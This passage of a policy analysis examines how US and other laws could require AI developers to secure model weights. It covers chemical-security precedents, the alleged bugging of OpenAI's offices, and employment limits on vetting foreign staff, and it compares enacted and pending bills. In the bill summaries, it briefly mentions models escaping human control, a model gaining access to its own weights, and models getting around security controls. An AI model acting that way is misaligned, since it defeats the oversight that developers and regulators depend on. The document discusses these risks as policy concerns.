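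A written security plan would help a thief, so companies need to trust the agency that receives it. Congress required courts hearing enforcement cases to treat chemical companies' plans as if they were classified. The Atomic Energy Act gives similar protection to Safeguards Information about nuclear plants. In *Proposed cyber rule for pipeline, rail entities responds to industry concerns* (Livesay, 2024), a TSA official said that worries about how the government handles sensitive information had shaped what the 2024 proposal would make companies submit. An AI law could reduce the danger further by letting inspectors read the most sensitive pages at the developer's office without taking a copy.

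Expiry dates caused opposite problems in the two cases. The chemical programme ended because its whole legal basis had a deadline, which let a single senator hold up a renewal bill that almost every member of the House supported. The pipeline directives have deadlines too, but TSA's power to issue them does not, so officials can keep renewing them without a vote in Congress. Congress could give an AI security agency permanent authority and make each emergency order expire unless a separate board approved it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic would have been easier to defend if it had included such a deadline and review.

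The board would need to work more openly than TSA's. DHS (2025) announced in January 2025 that TSA's board had ratified two pipeline directives the previous June and August. By then, one directive had been in force for more than half of the year that ratification allows.

### Listing the example developer's model

If Congress adapted the chemical standards to AI and listed the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the example developer would have to report, because it trained its model with three times that amount. Officials would then assess how much damage a thief could do with the weights, how easily someone could steal them and whether foreign spies were likely to try. They might put the model in Tier 1 if it could write working attack code without expert help.

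The top-tier duty might require the company to detect and stop a hacker or a single employee before either could remove a complete copy of the weights. The company would choose how. If the weights filled two terabytes, for example, it might let no more than ten gigabytes a day leave its servers without approval from two managers, apart from answers to customers, which it would monitor separately. A thief staying under the limit would need 200 days to copy everything, which would give the company time to respond, as a fence delays an intruder until guards arrive.

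Under a scheme modeled on the chemical rules, a company where 300 employees could access the model weights would have to check their backgrounds and send their names to the government. Non-citizens could keep their jobs, since the chemical rules required a legal right to work but not citizenship. The company would also have to report incidents and admit inspectors. The scheme would fully cover four of the six cleared-contractor duties: vetted staff, controlled access, incident reporting and inspection. It would partly cover insider threats and would not cover foreign ownership.

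The first problem with applying the chemical rules to AI is that they depend on quantity. A ton of chlorine is more dangerous than a pound, so a company can escape the rules by holding less. A thief could do as much harm with one copy of a model's weights as with fifty, although extra copies give the thief more places to steal from. A threshold for AI therefore has to measure the model itself. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it.

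The danger a model poses also changes over time. Chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 2007, but stolen weights lose much of their value to an enemy once equally capable models are free to download. Officials would need to raise thresholds and move models to lower tiers regularly, which a chemical regulator rarely has to do.

The chemical rules also applied to each site where chemicals were held. An AI developer may keep its weights in several rented data centres, so Congress would have to decide whether the developer, the data centre's owner or both must protect them. The chemical approach suggests that anyone who holds the weights should owe the duty, including cloud companies that only store them, which a rule aimed only at developers would not cover.

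The staff checks would need the most change. The terrorist watch list made sense for finding someone who might blow up a chemical tank, but a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit an employee who is not on it. A duty to guard model weights would also in effect forbid a developer that wanted to publish them from doing so. That again raises the First Amendment problem, which a chemical company does not face when the government tells it to secure its chlorine.

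The developer may have to report incidents sooner under a separate 2022 statute, which directs CISA to make companies in critical infrastructure, including information technology, report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA's proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, probably including the example developer, which is too large for the small-business exemption. A theft of the weights could well count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. But the rule was due in October 2025 and CISA had not finished it by June 2026. It would also require the company only to report a theft, not to prevent one.

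## Background checks and nationality limits for AI company staff

Chemical companies could have their staff checked against the terrorist watch list because Congress had created a programme for this. AI developers have no such programme, so they vet their staff under ordinary employment law, which limits what they may ask and whom they may turn away. The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI shows that those limits matter a great deal, but also that some checks would have achieved little.

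### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco around September 30, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The complaint accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, of installing it. He had no authority to attend meetings in that room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with the government. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* also reports an allegation that he later left a bag in the building containing his wallet and a second recorder.

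On October 9, federal agents arrested a Saudi man who worked at OpenAI, and the company dismissed him. The October 27 indictment charges him with intercepting oral communications, not with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes. The maximum sentence is five years, and he has pleaded not guilty.

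Prosecutors have since made allegations that go beyond the charges. In a November 23 filing, they said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government (The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. A week before that filing, prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on November 24, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The next day, prosecutors asked for his return to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke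 Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. The trial is due to start on January 20, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

OpenAI has said it has no indication that the Saudi man suspected of spying on it improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. An ordinary check before hiring would probably have reassured the company, because he had lived in California since 2015, held degrees from MIT and Berkeley, and had interned at Meta and Microsoft, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Government investigators ask about foreign contacts, so they might have learned of some of the contacts prosecutors now describe, if those began before he was hired. But many people from Saudi Arabia know Saudi officials for innocent reasons, and his lawyer says he has no special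 or covert ties to the government.

Monitoring what employees do had a better chance of working. The company's cameras had allegedly recorded him near the conference room on several earlier dates. A company can follow up on signs like that without any new law, whatever the employee's nationality.

### Citizenship and national origin

Since 1986 the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (section 1324b) has barred employers from refusing to hire or dismissing someone because of national origin or, for some people, citizenship status. The protection against citizenship discrimination covers citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. It does not cover workers on temporary visas or permanent residents who do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

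A developer may therefore reject an engineer because she needs a work visa, but may not reject a refugee because he is not a citizen. It may also prefer a citizen over a foreigner if the two are equally qualified, though two candidates for a research post rarely are.

Section 1324b covers hiring, recruitment and dismissal, but its general rule does not mention assignments. A company therefore might not violate it by employing a permanent resident but barring them from the server room. Other laws do cover assignments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars national origin discrimination in all the conditions of a job, and a civil rights law of 1866, now section 1981 of title 42, protects the right to make contracts on equal terms. The Second Circuit has held that the 1866 law bars private employers from discriminating against noncitizens, but the Fifth Circuit has held that it does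 not.

The law distinguishes national origin from citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a clothing company did not violate Title VII when it refused to hire a Mexican citizen because she was not an American, since it employed many Americans of Mexican descent. But an AI company would be discriminating by national origin if it kept an American citizen away from its model weights because she was born in Shanghai, however sincerely its managers feared that Chinese officials might put pressure on her parents, who still live there.

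The government can lift both bars on discrimination. The U.S. Code (2020) lets an employer discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or where the Attorney General decides that it is essential for doing business with an agency. Title VII lets an employer exclude someone who fails a requirement imposed in the interest of national security, but only under a security programme that rests on a federal statute or an executive order. A developer's own security policy doesn't qualify, however strict it is.

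Both exceptions mention executive orders, but they only excuse an employer from discrimination law and give the President no power over private hiring. An order requiring developers to hire citizens would still need a basis in a statute or the Constitution. If courts later struck down the order, a company that had dismissed people under it might have to defend itself against their claims.

### Employers that misread the export rules

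Existing export controls do not require employees to be citizens. The most common mistake is to assume otherwise, and several employers have paid penalties for it. The deemed-export rule, which Commerce used against Anthropic, does restrict what foreign employees may see, but permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum count as "U.S. persons" and need no licence. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) states that the rules "don't contain employment or hiring requirements".

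| Employer | Year | Penalty | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance, a law firm | 2018 | $132,000 | Kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project to review controlled documents |
| Honda Aircraft | 2019 | $44,626 | Advertised jobs only for citizens or, in some cases, citizens and permanent residents |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2021 | $37,008 | Considered only citizens for mechanics' jobs in Florida |
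| General Motors | 2023 | $365,000 | Made permanent residents show a foreign passport |

General Motors combined its checks for permission to work and export control, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023). An employer may not dictate which documents a new employee uses to prove she can work. The Justice Department advises companies to run the export check separately, and only for people whose jobs involve controlled technology.

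None of these sums would be large for a frontier developer, but the largest case could have been more serious. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, the rocket company, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to consider them. SpaceX denied wrongdoing and said that export laws impose "strict limitations on who it can employ". Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk's SpaceX* also quotes the objection that the company "couldn't even hire Canadian citizens". That does little to answer the allegation, because a Canadian on a work visa may need an export licence and a refugee does not.

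No court decided who was right. SpaceX persuaded a federal judge in Texas to pause the case while it challenged the constitutionality of the administrative judges who hear such claims, and in February 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop the suit permanently, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025). Officials may be less eager to bring such cases, but the statute hasn't changed, and a rejected applicant can file a charge herself within 180 days.

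Discrimination law also protects Americans from companies that favour foreigners. Facebook agreed to a settlement of about $14 million over its hiring of visa holders and its sponsorship of them for permanent residence (Bloomberg Government, *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*, 2022). That is many times what any employer in the table paid.

### Checks on an employee's past

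A private employer can learn a good deal about an applicant if it follows the required procedure. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that buys a background report must tell the applicant in writing and get her written permission. If it plans to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy so that she can point out errors, such as a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else with the same name.

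State law can further restrict background checks. California, home to several frontier developers, bars most employers from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional offer, and they must then weigh the offence against the job before withdrawing the offer. The state allows credit reports only for certain positions, including those with access to valuable trade secrets, which would cover engineers who can access the model weights. The limit on criminal checks does not apply where another law requires the employer to make them, so a federal vetting statute could remove much of California's procedure.

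Polygraphs are the most tightly restricted of these checks. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or even request a lie-detector test. One exception lets the government test employees of certain defence and intelligence contractors, but it doesn't cover companies without such contracts. Another applies to specific losses, including those from industrial espionage. If a developer found a recorder in its conference room, it could ask an employee who had access to the room to take a test if there were reasonable grounds to suspect him, but it could not test all its researchers every year as a precaution. California also bars private employers from making a test a condition of keeping a job.

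The polygraph ban probably weakens security less than it seems to. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

### When the government does the vetting

A company that rejects someone on its own initiative must obey employment law but not the Constitution, which restrains governments. If government officials decide who may keep a private job, the employee can make constitutional arguments. The Supreme Court's first major case on security clearances involved such a decision.

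William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and a senior manager at a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 officials revoked his clearance because of alleged associations with Communists, relying on statements from unnamed informants he could not question. Without a clearance he lost his job and could not find another in his field, and he ended up as an architectural draughtsman on about a quarter of his old salary. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled for him. It held that officials could not take away his livelihood without letting him confront the informants unless the President or Congress had explicitly authorized them to do so. It did not decide whether the Constitution gave him a right to confront them. The next year President Eisenhower issued an order that gave contractors' employees a hearing and spelled out when officials could still rely on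 secret witnesses.

The Court took a similar approach to citizenship in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), when it struck down a federal rule that excluded most non-citizens from civil service jobs. The agency that wrote the rule had no responsibility for foreign affairs, and neither Congress nor the President had clearly chosen the policy. President Ford then adopted the policy by executive order, and lower courts upheld the order.

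In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), thirty-five years after Greene lost his job, the Supreme Court made the government's clearance decisions much harder to challenge. The Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State, because of old convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and then dismissed him. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the Navy was right about him. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that outsiders are badly placed to second-guess a prediction about whom to trust with secrets. Courts still hear some constitutional claims, as the Court confirmed later that year in *Webster v. Doe*, a case about a dismissed CIA employee.

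*Egan* rests on the President's power to control access to the government's own secrets, which makes it harder for the government to apply the decision to AI companies, whose model weights are their own property. If officials barred a researcher from accessing her company's weights, she could argue that her case is closer to Greene's because the government was interfering with a private job. The government would also lack the contract that gave the Pentagon a say over Greene's employer. Its best reply is that judging whether someone is a spy takes the same expertise no matter who owns the secret.

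A court might defer to officials about the danger but still require that the person affected receive notice and a chance to respond. The aviation case *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) supports this approach. Two Saudi pilots lost their American licences after officials decided that they posed a security risk. The D.C. Circuit found that the pilots had received due process because they could respond in writing, even though they never saw the classified evidence.

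### Whether a developer could ask for vetting

AI companies mostly cannot get the government to investigate their staff, even if they ask. No agency can sponsor a company for a clearance merely to protect the company's own weights, and employers have no general right to search FBI records. Congress has opened those records to particular groups, such as banks and nuclear plants, and a 2004 law lets employers have their security guards checked through state agencies. A developer might therefore be able to get an FBI check on its security guards but not on the engineers who have access to its weights.

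Agencies may also refuse to help without a statute, as Homeland Security did over voluntary watch-list checks for chemical companies.

State legislatures could authorise part of the vetting. A 1972 federal law lets the FBI share criminal records with state and local officials for employment and licensing decisions if a state statute approved by the US Attorney General authorises the check. California could pass such a statute for staff with access to model weights, and a state office could read the records and tell the company who had passed. These checks would find convictions, but foreign intelligence services have good reason to recruit people who have none.

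### What excluding foreign staff gains and costs

There is evidence for excluding staff by nationality. Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets* describes the charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026. Prosecutors said he took more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI supercomputing centres while covertly working for companies in China. Ding is a Chinese national, and Chinese firms could offer him a career at home, which would tempt an engineer with no ties there less. Foreign governments can also threaten employees' relatives who live under their control.

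But nationality limits stop only some spies. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, employed many foreign scientists, including the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave the design to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, did much the same. The limits also don't stop thieves from outside the company. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its designs from an employee forum (*Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024).

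MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked papers at a leading AI conference, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions came originally from China and 37% from the United States. Many of those from China have since become citizens or permanent residents, so a citizens-only rule would exclude fewer people than the figure suggests, but the loss would still be large. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, accepted the risk of employing foreign nationals: "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology."

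Staff who leave take their knowledge with them. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties, spent five years under restrictions that kept him in the country, and then went to China, where he led the missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former Navy official, called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did". One case from the 1950s can't show how often this happens, and some AI researchers would go to Canada or Britain rather than China. But an engineer who has trained a frontier model knows things that a rival laboratory would pay for, so limiting what each person can copy is much safer than dismissing people because of their nationality.

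### The example developer's thousand foreign employees

Assume again that 400 of the example developer's thousand non-citizens are permanent residents and 600 hold visas. Today the company may not dismiss the 400 for lacking citizenship, except perhaps any who have put off applying for it. If it did, the penalty for a first offence would be at most $2,000 a person, or $800,000 in all, before adjusting the statute's original figures for inflation. An administrative judge could also order the company to rehire them with back pay, which would probably cost far more.

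The 600 visa holders have less protection. The company could generally stop sponsoring visas for new recruits. If it dismissed its existing visa holders as a group, it would risk claims under Title VII, particularly if most of them came from one or two countries. In some courts, it would also risk claims under the Civil Rights Act of 1866. People on the most common skilled-worker visa normally have 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country, so a mass dismissal would send some of them to foreign competitors.

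The better approach needs no legal exception. The company can cut the number of people with access to the weights to 300, choose them by job, require two people to approve any large copy, and monitor the behaviour of all 300 in the same way. If non-citizens make up a third of the group, it would include about 40 permanent residents and 60 visa holders.

An export licence requirement for the weights would affect access for only the 60. The company could ask everyone in the 300 posts for proof of status, explain why, and keep those who need a licence away from the files until it arrives. The Justice Department expects employers to allow reasonable time for a licence, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, so the company shouldn't turn down a good candidate because she needs one. If Commerce refused someone a licence, the company would have to move her to other work, and Title VII's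 security exception would probably protect the company. The 40 permanent residents would keep their access, and the company could not use the licence requirement to justify removing them.

If Congress wrote a vetting statute that followed the nuclear rules, the hundred non-citizens could keep their access by passing the same checks as everyone else. Some would wait longer than their American colleagues or fail for lack of evidence, because investigators cannot easily verify a childhood in Tehran or a job in Shenzhen. Congress would be wise to require a written reason and an independent review for anyone who fails, which would also answer the objection in *Greene*.

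If Congress required citizenship, the requirement would override both discrimination laws, and the courts would probably uphold an explicit choice by Congress about access to dangerous technology. The hundred noncitizens would lose their access, and they would also lose their jobs if the company had no other work for them. The rule would stop them from copying the weights, but some of them would have designed the model and would still know how to build another.

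## Bills and laws that would require developers to protect their models

Employment law limits how far a developer can vet its staff on its own initiative, but a legislature can lift those limits and order the developer to act. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that address security at frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Most of these measures require a developer to test its models or publish its own security policy, and very few would require it to meet an external standard.

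### Duties already enacted

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires for security | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Companies on the EU market whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, unless they show that it poses no systemic risk | "An adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
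| California's SB 53 | Companies with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Companies above the same two thresholds | Publish and follow a similar framework, which also covers unreleased weights | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

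The EU law requires an "adequate" level of security, while the two state laws mainly require companies to describe their own security. Article 55 of the EU law does not mention weights, but its preamble lists model theft among the dangers and securing weights among the remedies. Because "adequate" is vague, the European Commission, which enforces the duty, published a code of practice in July 2025 that companies may sign to help show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

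Under the code's security chapter, a company must state which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-government outsiders. It must list where unreleased weights are stored, limit who can open them, and run background checks on staff with access, unless it can show that other measures work as well. It must report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days. No enacted law comes closer to cleared-contractor duties for commercial weights. But the company does the vetting itself, and it must defend against foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack. The commitment also lapses for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

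California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires less. If a company's published framework let a thousand engineers copy the weights as long as the system logged their names, the company would break its framework only by failing to keep the log. The law requires a company to report the loss of its weights only if the loss "results in death or bodily injury", so the company need not report a spy's theft of the weights if no one is killed or injured.

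New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow California's model, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, whose main addition is a requirement for independent audits, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

Suppose the example developer earned $800 million last year and has spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years. Its model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so both state laws cover it. Article 55 also covers it, but only if it sells in Europe.

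### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), deals with weight security more directly than any other bill in Congress whose text is public. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and sorts them into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI, and for a "very large" one those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The example developer would be large but not very large.

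A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework covering, among other things, "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The wording resembles California's, but the bill adds a regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for every topic the frameworks must cover, including the security of weights.

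The government would argue that these rules can cover what a company does, because the bill defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". It could then require, for example, that two people approve any large copy of the weights. A rule on vetting would be harder to defend. An employee who sells the weights makes an unauthorised transfer, and screening is one way to prevent it, but the bill's word is "cybersecurity". The sponsors' explanation, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow". Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the Under Secretary could not count on a court accepting a broad reading.

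The bill treats theft more seriously than California law does. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be a "critical safety incident" even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. Failing to report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

Private developers would also have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the past five years, including, for example, a foreign fund with an 8% stake. A publicly traded company would have to name only owners of half or more, so it would not have to name a foreign government that held 30%. The bill would not require developers to report their owners' nationality, and it would not let officials require changes in a company's ownership.

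Outside auditors would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. They would have access to records, staff and systems, though the company could make them read sensitive papers on its premises. Only very large developers would have someone assess whether their frameworks were good enough. They would have to hire a licensed private reviewer, which would report at least every six months. If the example developer wrote a weak security policy that met the Under Secretary's minimum, its auditor would have to report that the company complied.

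The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders against a model whose development, release or internal use poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident. An order could depend on the absence of "specified safeguards or security measures", so officials who learned that a foreign service had recruited an engineer might forbid the company to use the model until it cut off the engineer's access. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "storage", but the power to issue orders does not mention storage, so the Secretary might be unable to act against a company that kept a finished, unused model on an unguarded server.

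According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it is pending in House committees. Any bill described here that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will die, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Bills that test models or shut them down

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make a government review compulsory, whereas Executive Order 14409 makes participation voluntary. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially changed version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help someone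 carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

The bill would require testing that, like the voluntary review, starts too late to prevent much theft. The NSA might recommend stronger security, but the reported terms do not require a company to protect a model it never intends to release. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department and the NSA. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and Gottheimer has already begun to talk about what the next Congress could pass.

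The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is aimed at models that escape human control. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off individual users and shut the whole system down. The bill covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. CISA would enforce it, with fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order.

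The bill would cover the example developer but would not make its weights any safer. A shutdown switch works on the company's own servers and would not affect a stolen copy. The bill's list of incidents includes a model gaining access to its own weights without permission, but not theft by people. The only duty that mentions a company's care of its weights is to preserve them as evidence after an emergency order, which might even require the company to keep a dangerous model it would rather delete.

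Other bills would make developers give the government information. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also by Moran, would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department. The earlier Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, went much further. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request to an Energy Department programme, and they could not release a model without complying, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would then have to protect its own copies, which spies could target instead of the company's. The company might have a claim for compensation if officials broke a promise of secrecy.

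### The Great American AI Act and the Senate talks

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer proposal that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, the US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). The rest of the draft has little on guarding weights. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would have GAO, Congress's audit agency, examine the measures that protect model weights. According to FedScoop, it would also authorise $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write voluntary guidelines on AI security. The audit would give Congress an independent account of how well developers guard their weights, which it now lacks, but would not require developers to improve.

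The draft's most disputed clause would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The House Democrats' commission on AI also declined to support it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Moving the frontier rules into a separate bill let the sponsors pursue them while avoiding much of that dispute.

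Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar are negotiating an AI bill, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government would have.

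A duty of care could cover security without mentioning it. If a company kept the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen on a poorly guarded server, and a thief stole and used them, a court might find that the company had been careless. But the reported duty concerns the design of the product, and a company could argue that its security measures are not part of the design. Cruz has said the talks are about biological and nuclear threats, so the duty might not cover a model whose main danger is hacking. If officials enforce the duty mainly after something goes wrong, a company will learn what care was required only after its weights have been taken abroad.

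### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

In October, Anthropic was showing congressional offices its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report of a Politico story. Under the draft, developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and the draft would bar all other departments and officials from suspending models. The danger would have to be about as large as the FRONTIER Act requires, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

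The reported terms include no duty to guard weights, but they do include protection against the kind of order that Anthropic received in June. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who also studied the Defense Production Act threat, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is weaker on suspension, because the Secretary would first have to persuade a judge, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act by signing an order. Whether requiring a judge's approval is a fault depends on how much one trusts the Secretary.

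OpenAI's request is broader and vaguer. On September 9 the company called for mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting and what Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, calls "stronger cybersecurity requirements". It also wants companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Of the two companies' proposals, only OpenAI's expressly asks for mandatory security rules. But OpenAI did not publish a bill, so it is unclear whether it wants a fixed standard, inspections or another published framework. A month later, federal agents arrested one of its engineers over the hidden recorder, which gave the company another reason to specify the rules it wants.

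OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which the governor signed. It calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard that Congress later adopts. Stanciuc comments that a company asking for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind. The warning is fair, because a large company can afford tests and audits that a new rival cannot, but that does not make a security rule a bad idea.

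### Treating weights as national security assets

Other proposals ask the government to treat model weights as it treats its own secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that developers protect their weights and training methods far too poorly to stop a foreign state, and that they should move to isolated data centres, secure workspaces and intensive vetting with government help. He expected the government to end up running the most advanced work itself, so his mechanism was a national project more than a statute. Feldman and colleagues called on Washington to take responsibility for developers' security, but they stopped well short of a national project and looked to powers the President already has.

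Congress could designate model weights by law. It could follow nuclear secrecy law and protect them automatically from the moment training ends, or it could let an official list particular models. An automatic rule would treat every company alike but would also cover harmless models. A list would be more precise, but a model would stay unprotected until the official listed it, and that official would have great power over the companies whose models are on the list. Under either approach, as under nuclear secrecy law, Congress would still have to write out the duties to vet staff and guard files.

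The strongest objection to designation is that it could restrict access too much. If the law treated weights as classified information, the example developer's foreign engineers could not ordinarily open files they had helped create, and customers might lose access too. A ban on release would also raise free-speech and property questions that remain unsettled for nuclear secrecy. Supporters can answer that Congress could, instead of adopting the whole classification system, follow the rules on Safeguards Information, which is unclassified and can be shared with non-citizens.

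Bills already before Congress would protect model weights more cautiously. One, introduced in both chambers, would have the NSA write security guidance for AI companies. PYMNTS reports that the guidance would cover protecting model weights, limiting insider threats, controlling access to networks and countering espionage. This would come close to the cleared-contractor duties, but companies would not have to follow it. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA would visit facilities and interview experts while preparing the guidance. A regulator that needed a standard quickly could later draw on this work.

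Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in an unofficial tracker, describes a House bill that would instead penalize foreign adversaries who extract the key technical features of closed American models. A committee approved an amended version in April. Penalties on a foreign laboratory cost American companies nothing and create no problems with their staff, but they work only if someone identifies the thief, and they cannot recover stolen weights.

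The US Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024 combined security with licensing. It would have set up an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. An outline its sponsors published earlier that year called for cybersecurity standards to stop models from leaking before release. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, dated November 2026, would sort models by hazard level and station resident examiners inside the companies that build them. It is unclear who issued the document, so it is not evidence that any official, legislator or company supports the plan. Both measures have precedents, as the chemical programme used similar tiers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at operating power plants.

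A resident examiner could notice things that a yearly auditor would miss. Suppose a company requires two managers to approve any copy of the weights, and during a rushed launch one manager starts lending the other his password. An auditor who later reads the log would see two approvals, but an examiner working on site might notice that the managers are sharing a password. An examiner is also one more person who knows where the weights are and how the company guards them, so a spy would have reason to recruit him. Examiners who spend years at one company may also start to see its problems as their own, which is a reason to rotate them.

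### Objections and replies

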